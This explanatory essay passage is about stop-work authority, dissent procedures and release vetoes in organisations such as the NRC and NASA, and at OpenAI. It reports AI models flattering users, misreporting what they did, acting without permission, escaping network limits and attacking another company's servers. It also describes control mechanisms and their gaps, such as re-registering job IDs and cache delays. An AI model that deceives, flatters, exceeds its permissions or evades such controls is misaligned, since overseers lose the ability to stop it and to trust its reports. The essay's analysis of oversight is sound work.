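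That seems poor advice for most people who could stop a dangerous job. Most workers in the RAD Group's poll expected to keep quiet about something unsafe, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle makes matters worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. They also concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept them secret if he had imagined a vote among everyone with access. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession as a central argument against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember when such defiance succeeded better than when it failed.

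An organisation can avoid settling that argument by asking people to report what they see and requiring several callers for a disruptive stop. If callers also hold back because others could call, the organisation corrects twice for the risk of a mistaken stop.

### Judging alike and waiting for others

The model's least realistic assumption is that people notice hazards independently. People on a shift had the same training and look at the same screens, and on the Deepwater Horizon they talked one another into the same wrong reading of a test. Suppose half of all hazards give no sign that anybody on the shift could notice, and each person notices each of the others with probability 0.4. Each person's average chance of noticing a hazard is still 0.2, but the one-caller rule catches only 50% of hazards and the two-caller rule catches 48%. When one person sees a hazard, several usually do, so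 requiring a second caller means missing few additional hazards. The one-caller rule would be better only if a missed hazard were worse than about 4,500 false stops.

Adding any number of people with the same blind spot would not raise the 50%, but adding a watcher with different experience could, such as a kidney nurse among general nurses. Engineers have a similar worry about duplicated equipment. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) concludes that the main concern in the redundant reactor safety systems it analyses is hardware failing from a common cause.

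Requiring several signals before a system stops also offers little protection against false alarms when one fault can produce them all. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine with three controllers and two-out-of-three voting, which should have kept running if one controller failed. It shut down anyway, and the logs showed simultaneous fire, gas and emergency-button signals although there was no emergency.

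People are also less likely to act when they think others could, which psychologists call the bystander effect. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students hear what seemed to be another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the fit ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. If five people each acted independently with probability 0.31, at least one would act 84% of the time, no better than one person who thought nobody else could hear. The experiment was small and involved strangers, so a trained crew might do better. But giving everyone a stop button could add very little protection unless the organisation also makes particular people responsible for watching.

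### What false stops do to the next call

Under the one-caller rule in the example, 107 of every 108 stops are false. People who hear many false alarms tend to respond slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive care units in 31 days. They checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 89% of them false.

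A supervisor who has seen a hundred false stops may restart the system without checking for a hazard. If this happens after more than three in ten real stops, the one-caller rule catches fewer hazards than a two-caller rule whose stops everyone takes seriously, and the extra stops also waste the organisation's time.

If half of the ten stop calling because nobody responds, the one-caller rule catches 67% of hazards instead of 89%, and the two-caller rule catches 26% instead of 62%. The two-caller rule also discourages callers itself, since in 27% of hazards exactly one person calls and nothing happens.

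Some people might call stops for reasons other than safety, such as delaying a rival team or gaining leverage in a pay dispute. If one of the ten did this in one shift out of twenty, false stops would rise from 9.6% to 14% of safe shifts under the one-caller rule, but only from 0.43% to 0.84% under the two-caller rule. An organisation can deter this by recording who called each stop and why, but if managers use the record to punish honest mistakes, they will deter honest callers too.

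Committee members can also vote strategically without bad intentions, by taking each other's votes into account. Sah and Stiglitz find that such members would still vote according to what they see if each approves good projects more than half the time and bad ones less than half. People who miss four hazards in five don't meet this condition. But Sah and Stiglitz add that weaker conditions would also be enough, so these people might still vote according to what they see.

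### A short pause first

The thresholds are ratios of the cost of a missed hazard to the cost of a false stop, so making a false stop cheaper has the same effect as making a missed hazard more serious. If a missed hazard costs $1 million and a false stop costs $10,000, the ratio is 100 and the two-caller rule is best. Cutting the cost of a false stop to $1,000, perhaps by halting one segment instead of the whole operation, raises the ratio to 1,000 and makes the one-caller rule best.

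An organisation can also let any one person trigger a pause, during which an investigator decides whether to extend it to a full stop. Toyota does something similar when a pull of the cord summons a team leader before the line halts. Suppose a pause costs a twentieth as much as a full stop, and the investigator confirms 95% of real hazards and 5% of false alarms. This system catches 85% of hazards, and its pauses and needless full stops together cost as much as about 9.6 false full stops per thousand shifts. The two-caller rule catches 62% and costs about 4.3. The pause is better than the two-caller rule once a missed hazard costs more than about 24 false stops, whereas letting one caller trigger a full stop is better than that rule only above about 340. Above about 1,900, the one-caller full stop is also better than the pause, because the investigator dismisses 5% of the real hazards reported.

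These figures assume that the pause itself is safe, that nothing goes wrong before it takes effect, that somebody capable is free to investigate and that the system can resume where it left off. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder for reversible acts, though undoing mistakes still wastes resources and people who disagree may keep reversing each other's decisions. Having a named person authorise the restart prevents these repeated reversals.

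### Stopping and launching

Letting anyone stop a system is the same as requiring everyone to agree to continue. An organisation that wants protection against running a dangerous system should therefore let one person stop it and require more than one to launch it. If any of ten managers could release an AI system alone, and each independently had a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them would release a dangerous system. Requiring approval from two independent reviewers with the same error rate would cut that to 1%.

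Adding required approvals stops being worthwhile sooner than adding people who can call a pause. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of good releases, requiring two approvals blocks 19% of them and requiring ten blocks 65%. A blocked release may be delayed for months, whereas a mistaken pause can end in minutes. Sah and Stiglitz also point out that reviewing in sequence takes longest. Five sixty-day reviews take 300 days in sequence, but 60 days if they run at the same time.

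Supporters of vetoes sometimes answer only part of this objection. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes vetoes over military uses of AI research. It argues that these would not stall research, because they leave the research itself alone, apply only where there is a clear military risk, and should add only 30 to 60 days to work that takes years. That estimate covers the time a review takes, but not the good projects that a mistaken reviewer blocks. Those projects may be the larger loss, and their number grows with the number of bodies that hold a veto.

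OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November 2026, has different rules for starting and stopping research jobs that involve AI agents. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that these jobs need an approved safety case before they can run, while a single termination request blocks further output within 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that a researcher or a monitoring system can send the request. It adds that OpenAI has not said how many jobs the system has ended or how many of those stops followed false alerts, so outsiders can't estimate what share of stops were mistaken.

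Stopping an automated system should take more people when the system is itself a safeguard. Switching off the invented hospital's alert for every ward would leave other patients without a warning, so a nurse who did it alone would be acting more like someone launching a system than a sailor halting a launch. She could reasonably be allowed to suspend the alert's standard fluid order for one dialysis patient, or for her ward until the end of the shift. Removing the alert permanently should require agreement from people who know what it catches elsewhere.

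## Dissent procedures and veto rights over release decisions

Members of an organisation can object to an automated system without halting it. They may think the organisation shouldn't launch the next version, or should never have launched the current one, and such disagreements can take weeks to settle. A dissent procedure entitles the objector to an answer, while a veto allows whoever holds it to block a release.

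The invented hospital could let its kidney nurse file a written objection that the medical director has to answer, or it could let the head of kidney care block the alert on that ward. An objection only takes time to answer, so the hospital can let everyone file one. It has to give vetoes to fewer people, because each new veto holder will block some good projects by mistake.

### A written answer at the nuclear regulator

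The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two dissent procedures. According to an NRC poster, the choice between them depends on timing. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to agree to it and file a non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion.

A directive that the NRC (2023) issued in July 2023 sets out what happens to a differing professional opinion:

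1. The employee first discusses the matter with a supervisor, and files the opinion if that doesn't resolve it.
2. The head of the relevant office or region sets up a panel of employees who know the subject. The person who filed has a say in who sits on it.
3. The panel reports its conclusions. The office head decides, and sends the employee the decision and the reasons for it. The target for all this was 135 business days.
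4. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners in some cases. The office head must submit a statement on the contested points. The target for an appeal was another 77 business days.

If the decision leads to changes, the office head sets dates for them and has to tell the employee about delays. This helps because a manager could otherwise agree with an objection and then do nothing about it. A case that used the full time allowed at both levels would take about ten months, but senior officials are expected to act sooner if a filing seems to raise an immediate danger to the public.

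A non-concurrence can reach the decision-makers together with the proposal it disputes. When NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve changes to the agency's baseline inspections, they noted in their paper that a colleague had filed a non-concurrence about a screening process and that they had considered it.

The best-known differing professional opinion concerned the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector there, argued that the agency was not holding the plant to the earthquake rules in its licence after geologists found a new fault nearby. He filed a non-concurrence and then, in 2013, a differing professional opinion. The agency ruled against him and rejected his appeal in 2014. He got a hearing and an answer, so the rulings against him don't show that the procedure failed. It would have failed if the panel had been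 unable to properly consider his argument, which is hard for an outsider to judge.

Few people use either procedure. The agency's staff make thousands of decisions a year and file about ten objections or fewer, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Most disagreements may well end in a conversation with a supervisor, but some people probably keep quiet out of fear. The 2023 directive forbids reprisals by managers or colleagues and sends allegations of reprisal to the agency's inspector general. The NRC considered a 2018 study of reprisal and its "chilling effect" on staff who raise concerns when it revised the directive. The agency evidently thought that fear was a problem, though we can't infer from this how many people suffered for filing.

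In March 2026 the NRC cut its deadlines to 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence and 11 to 21 for a differing professional opinion. Non-concurrences had historically taken 59. Congress had told the NRC to make the delay proportionate to the safety significance of the disagreement, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended much the same. Two trial non-concurrences took 7.5 days on average. Staff who handle a case now work on nothing else until they finish it, which may explain much of the time saved.

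A fast answer is more useful than a slow one, especially for software that changes every few weeks. But the NRC also uses a new screening tool that ranks each objection by safety significance and gives the low-ranked ones less attention. Sometimes people disagree about the significance itself. Peck's managers would have ranked his concern low if they had relied on their own view of the earthquake risk. Screening is safer if someone outside the disputed office does the ranking, or if the objector can contest it.

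### Diplomats who put their disagreement in writing

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats use it to tell senior officials that they disagree with a policy, and the department's Policy Planning Staff replies. Under the department's rules as of January 2026, these messages don't need the official review required for some other staff statements, so a supervisor can't delay or soften them.

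It is much less clear whether the messages change policy. Some people credit a 1992 message about the genocide in Bosnia with helping to bring about the Dayton peace agreement, but the agreement came three years later and had many other causes. In 2017 about 1,000 diplomats signed a message against President Trump's order banning travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary publicly told them to get with the programme or go. The administration later replaced the order, but courts had already blocked it.

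The Foreign Service Journal (2026) claims that a more recent message against dismantling the foreign aid agency USAID prompted inquiries in Congress. The government closed the agency anyway, and the message may have informed people outside the department more than it influenced anyone inside it. The journal also has an interest in describing the message as a success, because its publisher, the diplomats' professional association, gave an award to the ten officers behind it.

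Formal protection also seems to do little if the people who decide on promotions dislike dissent. AlterNet, summarising a Politico report, describes "a pervasive sense of fear" at many diplomatic posts about voicing even basic policy disagreements, and promotion criteria that include "fidelity" to the administration's goals. The officials spoke anonymously and the report gives no figures. Still, such a criterion could discourage diplomats from dissenting even if they never see anyone punished for it.

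### NASA's separate line of authority

NASA has both a dissent procedure and something close to a veto, largely because of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Foam struck the shuttle's left wing at launch in January 2003, and engineers asked for the military to photograph the damage. Managers did not pursue the requests. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email calling this wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

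The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost, because a manager who answers for the launch date has a reason to find a waiver acceptable.

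NASA's rules for spaceflight projects, as revised in 2021, give this role to engineering, safety and medical officials called technical authorities. Their authority comes from the Administrator, who heads NASA, through a separate chain from the project managers', and the projects they check don't fund them. If a technical authority refuses a waiver, the project manager cannot overrule them. The dispute goes up a level and, if necessary, to the Administrator.

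Anyone else on a project can file a formal dissent. A person who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or ask for a review higher up. In a review, the two sides together write down the facts and their positions, and the next manager up decides. The objector has checked the document that the manager reads, so the reason for the objection is more likely to reach the manager accurately.

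The system was tested in 2006, before the launch of the shuttle Discovery, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against flying until engineers had fixed a remaining foam hazard. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly. He reasoned that the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two officials did not contest the decision further. Discovery returned safely, though one safe landing is weak evidence of whether the risk was worth taking. Unlike in 2003, the objection reached the person responsible for the launch with its reasons intact, and he gave reasons for his decision. The case also shows that a technical authority has no veto over the Administrator.

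### Works councils in Germany

German works councils, which employees elect to represent them in their company, have a stronger right over a narrower subject. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers much ordinary software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a decision that binds both.

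Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023), in *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, studied what such rights achieve in Germany and Norway. Algorithmic management means using software to assign, monitor or evaluate people's work. The researchers found that worker representatives had used their rights, together with data-protection law, to limit how managers could monitor individuals and use the results against them. These were case studies of workplaces with well-organised representatives, and a works council with little time or expertise might achieve much less.

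The right also depends on whether the software monitors staff. A works council could use it on the invented hospital's alert if the software records which nurse dismissed each page, and could even refuse to agree until the hospital improved the alert. But this part of the law gives the council no say over whether the alert is right about dialysis patients. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The company had no access to what staff did there, so the court did not have to consider whether using ChatGPT was a good idea.

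### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is an unusually well-documented case of a company hearing a warning and launching anyway. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, to the point of validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had noticed the problem by 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

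Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

The testers had noticed a problem but could not say exactly what it was. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy. The decision-makers therefore had an incomplete argument against the release and figures in favour of it.

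Those figures were weaker evidence than they looked. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which can favour agreeable answers, and the A/B test then relied on whether users liked the result. A model that has learned to flatter people will tend to do well when similar people rate it. The testers were the only check that didn't share this bias, and OpenAI gave their judgement less weight because they had no numbers to support it.

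OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call" and added tests for sycophancy to its deployment process. It also said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. For some updates, it planned an extra trial phase in which volunteer users give feedback. These changes give testers' impressions more weight, but OpenAI did not name anyone whose objection would be enough to stop a launch. It has also not said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If that happens often, letting any vague unease block a launch would hold up many good updates.

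### Who can hold back a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, gives a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff the role of recommending what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decision and is the only body with anything like a veto over that decision.

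OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had no veto over releases when it was set up in May 2024. Its task was to make recommendations to the board (Carrier Management, 2024). By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing it as able to delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. Later that year, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee a central part of the agreements under which they let OpenAI restructure. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, formally controlled by a non-profit foundation. The committee belongs to the foundation's board and can require safety measures, up to halting a release.

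The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* profiles the committee's chair, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the foundation's board and may attend all the company's board meetings, but only as an observer. In November 2025 he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. Six months later he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. His testimony appears in an assessment by Not For Private Gain (September 2026), a group critical of the restructuring.

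OpenAI held back a model more publicly that month. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, less than two months after GPT-6 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints parts of a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model did worse than the old one in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

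The contrast with GPT-4o is encouraging. In 2025 OpenAI used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches, and in 2026 deception was one of its stated reasons for not launching. But the company's situation had also changed. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and it was already selling a strong model, so it had less to lose by not launching this one. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. The Journal reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, which suggests that their reasons reached the people who decided. It did not report whether the committee or the advisory group had any part in the decision.

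OpenAI has added release gates since then. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from internal use to the public. The company's research jobs also need approved safety cases, as the previous section described. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases help dissenters because the company has to write down its reasoning first. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe can then point to the faulty step in the argument instead of having to build the whole case against it.

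Somebody still has to judge whether a model has passed. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open when a review is required. In August 2026 it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. Spreading the work might bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, but it also leaves fewer people whose only job is to object.

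### What became of the pledges to pause

A company can also commit in advance to stop under certain conditions. An early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared three policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Such a condition would act as a veto that no particular person has to hold, because the company would have to stop if anyone showed that its safeguards were inadequate.

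Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may make nobody safer. OpenAI has complained of a similar problem. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it said that pausing the training of its most capable models had hurt it competitively, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It therefore wants common standards.

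The change matters a great deal to a member with a concern, though. Under the old pledge, an Anthropic researcher who proved that the safeguards were inadequate would have given the company sufficient reason to pause. Under the new policy, the company might still refuse to pause because of a competitor's progress, which her evidence doesn't address. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is.

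Anthropic still sometimes delays training. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company said this was unrelated to any security incident. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company delayed that stage for a recent model to strengthen security. These delays show that a company can hold back without a binding promise, but not that it would do so when an employee asks and management disagrees.

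Disagreement over release decisions seems to be common. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were divided over their unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some wanted to stop training new models, while others believed that the problems could be solved. They also argued over whether to keep the most capable models for internal use only. Their worries included models learning to game the rewards used in training and increasingly hiding their reasoning. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back releases even when this is costly. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

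The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show what most staff think. Mint, also summarising Axios, describes some of them as doubting how seriously management takes safety. A written answer might help even if management didn't change its mind. Currently, a researcher who wants to halt training and sees it continue can't easily tell whether the executives considered and rejected the argument or never dealt with it. A procedure like the NRC's, with its new deadlines, would give the researcher an answer within about four weeks. Publishing a summary would also let outsiders judge the reasons, though a company would have to leave out details that might help attackers.

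### Who appoints and pays the veto holder

The arrangements described so far differ in who chooses the people with a say and who funds them.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Who funds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC review panel | The head of the office concerned, with others including the objector | The agency | Recommend |
| NASA technical authority | Senior officials outside the project | NASA, but not the project | Refuse a waiver, unless a higher level overrules it |
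| German works council | The employees | The employer | Withhold agreement until a conciliation committee decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | The company has to supply staff and resources | Delay or halt a release |

A works council can refuse its employer even though the employer funds it, because employees choose its members and the law protects them from dismissal. Depending on the organisation for funding therefore matters less than it appears, provided that the organisation can't remove the people who refuse or withhold information from them.

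OpenAI's committee looks weaker on both counts. In November 2025 its other three members also sat on the board of the company whose releases they review. In principle those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when they decide on safety. But they have to keep the two roles apart themselves, and outsiders can't see how well they do it. The agreements with the attorneys general required OpenAI to have a second director who sits only on the foundation's board by late October 2026. In September Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not yet named one, and that the two newest directors, who sit on both boards, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

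Getting information to the committee may be the bigger problem. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff. An unpublished agreement requires the company to provide what they need. Nobody outside knows whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's board has had this trouble before. Tasha McCauley, a former director, said in testimony reported by Courthouse News that the board was not highly confident that it was being informed. The committee can't veto a decision that it doesn't hear about, so its power depends on information reaching it, the same carrying stage that failed the invented nurse.

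OpenAI's committee is harder to abolish than most company bodies because two state attorneys general demanded it, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its own pledge whenever it liked. OpenAI's other commitments are less secure. In May 2026 it published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union, and OpenAI can be penalised for breaking that framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability appears only in the older, voluntary Preparedness Framework.

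### What an unused veto means

If a committee has never blocked a release, the company may have stopped bringing it unsafe models, or the committee may be unwilling to block anything. Suppose an outsider thinks a committee is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a weak one never blocks a release. If a strong committee would block one release in ten, it has a 12% chance of blocking none out of twenty, so after twenty approvals the outsider should be 89% sure that the committee is weak. But if the company fixes most problems before review because it expects a strong committee to block unsafe models, that committee might block only one release in fifty. Its chance of blocking none out of twenty is then 67%, and the outsider should be only 60% sure that the committee is weak.

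The absence of known objections is therefore weak evidence that a committee doesn't deter, and in 2025 the chair of OpenAI's committee would not say whether it had ever objected. His later testimony is better evidence. It described two formal delays, so the committee does sometimes object, but nobody can tell whether the delays were a serious burden on the company without knowing how long they lasted or what they concerned. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee or that the requests were easy to grant.

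If the veto works as a deterrent, it should have visible effects even when nobody uses it, such as safeguards added shortly before a review, models withdrawn before the committee sees them, and questions that send a team back for more tests. Kolter gave an example of the last when he said that requests for information had often delayed a model. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it questioned and what changed before it approved them, without revealing anything about the models.

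## Making a decision take effect in the running system

Suppose the nurse in the invented hospital finally reaches the medical director, who agrees that the alert is wrong about dialysis patients and asks for a change. The alert will still fire on the next dialysis patient until someone changes the software, and the director has to choose how much of it to change.

### Five sizes of change

The table runs from the smallest change to the largest.

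| Change | In the invented hospital | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Override one output | The nurse withholds the fluid | Permission to refuse, and another way to treat the patient |
| Edit a rule | The analyst changes how the score uses creatinine | Access to the rule, and a test on past patients |
| Exclude a group | The alert skips dialysis patients | A reliable record of who is in the group, and another way to watch them |
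| Roll back | The hospital returns to the previous version | A stored version that still works with everything around it |
| Stop completely | The alert goes off on every ward | Staff who can do the work by hand |

Larger changes are often quicker to make than smaller ones. Switching the alert off may take one click, but the analyst should test an edited rule on last year's patients before it goes live, to see which emergencies it would miss. The director can therefore suspend the standard fluid order on the kidney ward today and lift the suspension once the analyst has tested a better rule.

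Every change to the software needs an owner who has access to the setting and knows that changing it is their job. If the hospital bought the alert, its own analyst may be able to move the threshold or switch the alert off, while only the supplier can change how the score weighs creatinine. A second person needs the same access in case the owner is away.

Excluding a group or stopping completely also requires a manual fallback. EU law will require a stop button or something similar on high-risk AI systems, but a hospital will hesitate to press it if nobody has checked patients by hand for three years.

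The director also needs to know how long a change takes to take effect everywhere. OpenAI needed about a day to replace the sycophantic update to GPT-4o with the earlier version. A day may be tolerable for a chatbot that flatters people, but it's far too slow for an agent that is attacking another company's servers.

Rolling back to an earlier version can make a failure worse. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. When the market opened, old code on the eighth began sending out large numbers of unwanted orders. Staff responded by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. The old code had been harmless only while no orders of a new type reached it, and those orders were now arriving, so the rollback set it off on the other seven servers too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according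 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

### How Control Room stops a research job

OpenAI introduced Control Room on 9 November 2026 to make stopping fast and dependable. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the work models do across the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

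1. A researcher starts a job. The job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case and gives it an ID.
2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends its ID with the request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if the answer is yes.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
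5. The job's own code keeps running and can go on asking for output, but the engines refuse.

The stop works even if the job's code is faulty, because it doesn't rely on that code. Raj reports that OpenAI chose this design because its research jobs are decentralised and change often, while all their requests pass through a small number of uniform engines. The same reasoning applies to simpler systems, so a hospital that wants to be able to block the alert's fluid orders should do it in the ordering software, which every order has to pass through, and not in the alert.

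However, blocking a model's output doesn't undo what it has already done. If an agent has started a program on another machine, that program may keep running without further output from the model. The stop also applies to an ID, so if the rules let a researcher register the same job under a new ID, they could restart it without anyone's agreement.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the engines don't have to query the central service every time. Presumably an engine can act on a stored "yes" until it expires. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

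If Control Room itself fails, the engines deny all requests, which engineers call failing closed. This suits research, where an outage wastes time and computing power but rarely hurts anyone. It would be a bad design for the sepsis alert, because a broken permission service would leave every ward without warnings. Failing closed also gives researchers a reason to look for a way around Control Room during an outage. CIOL reports that OpenAI runs continuous automated checks for unauthorised engines that might bypass it.

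Control Room covers only research. According to Raj, OpenAI says that the systems serving its customers are more centralised and that it already has ways to take down a model running on them.

### What 35 seconds does not include

In September 2026, an agent in a training run used a gap in its network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. According to CIOL, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the request, and a human reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later, but the run continued until roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

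NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A reviewer who expects the software to end dangerous runs can reasonably infer that a run still going isn't dangerous. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, which OpenAI had described a month earlier, the teams were also about two hours late.

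If Control Room had existed and the reviewer had ordered a stop when acknowledging the alert, the agent would have lost access to the model about 16 minutes after its request instead of about 162. Control Room would have saved very little time if the reviewer had remained unsure for two and a half hours. Most of the possible time saving comes from deciding beforehand who gives the order. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not established that Control Room alone would have prevented the earlier incidents.

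Researchers and monitoring systems can both order a stop through OpenAI's Control Room, but neither CIOL nor ETV Bharat makes clear whether any employee can stop any team's job or whether researchers can stop only their own. If any employee can stop any job, Control Room gives OpenAI's staff stop-work authority over software. Otherwise, an engineer who is worried about a colleague's run still has to persuade the colleague to stop it.

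According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published counts of stops and false alerts, or any independent test of Control Room. Test results would be the easiest to publish, because they reveal nothing about incidents. If OpenAI stopped 100 randomly chosen jobs as a drill and every stop worked within 35 seconds, the failure rate would very probably be below 3%, because a system that failed 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests.

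The safety cases behind the jobs may also be less rigorous than the term suggests, and an approved case doesn't yet provide the kind of proof that aviation regulators expect. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published six weeks earlier, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines.

OpenAI uses a milder stop for models that work on long tasks. It says a monitor follows everything the model has done, pauses the session if the model seems to be getting around a limit, and alerts the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. False stops therefore do little harm. But the user, who wants the task finished, also decides whether to restart it. The offshore rules avoid this by naming someone to decide when work resumes.

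### What people write when they override an alert

Few members of an organisation ever order a full stop, but many override the system several times a day. If they give reasons, the owner could use them to work out which rule to edit. Hospitals have the most experience with this, because their software often prompts doctors and nurses for a reason when they dismiss an alert.

Doctors and nurses dismiss about 90% of alerts, according to *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), which notes that some of these refusals have good reasons. They also have little time to explain. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites an earlier count at a large academic health system, where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds per alert.

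The reasons people give in a few seconds are mostly poor. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) analysed about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. In 38% of cases the user selected no reason, and in another 43% the user chose "physician approved override", which identifies who agreed but not why. Users typed something in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and two thirds of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter repeated, so only about one override in a thousand had a meaningful written reason.

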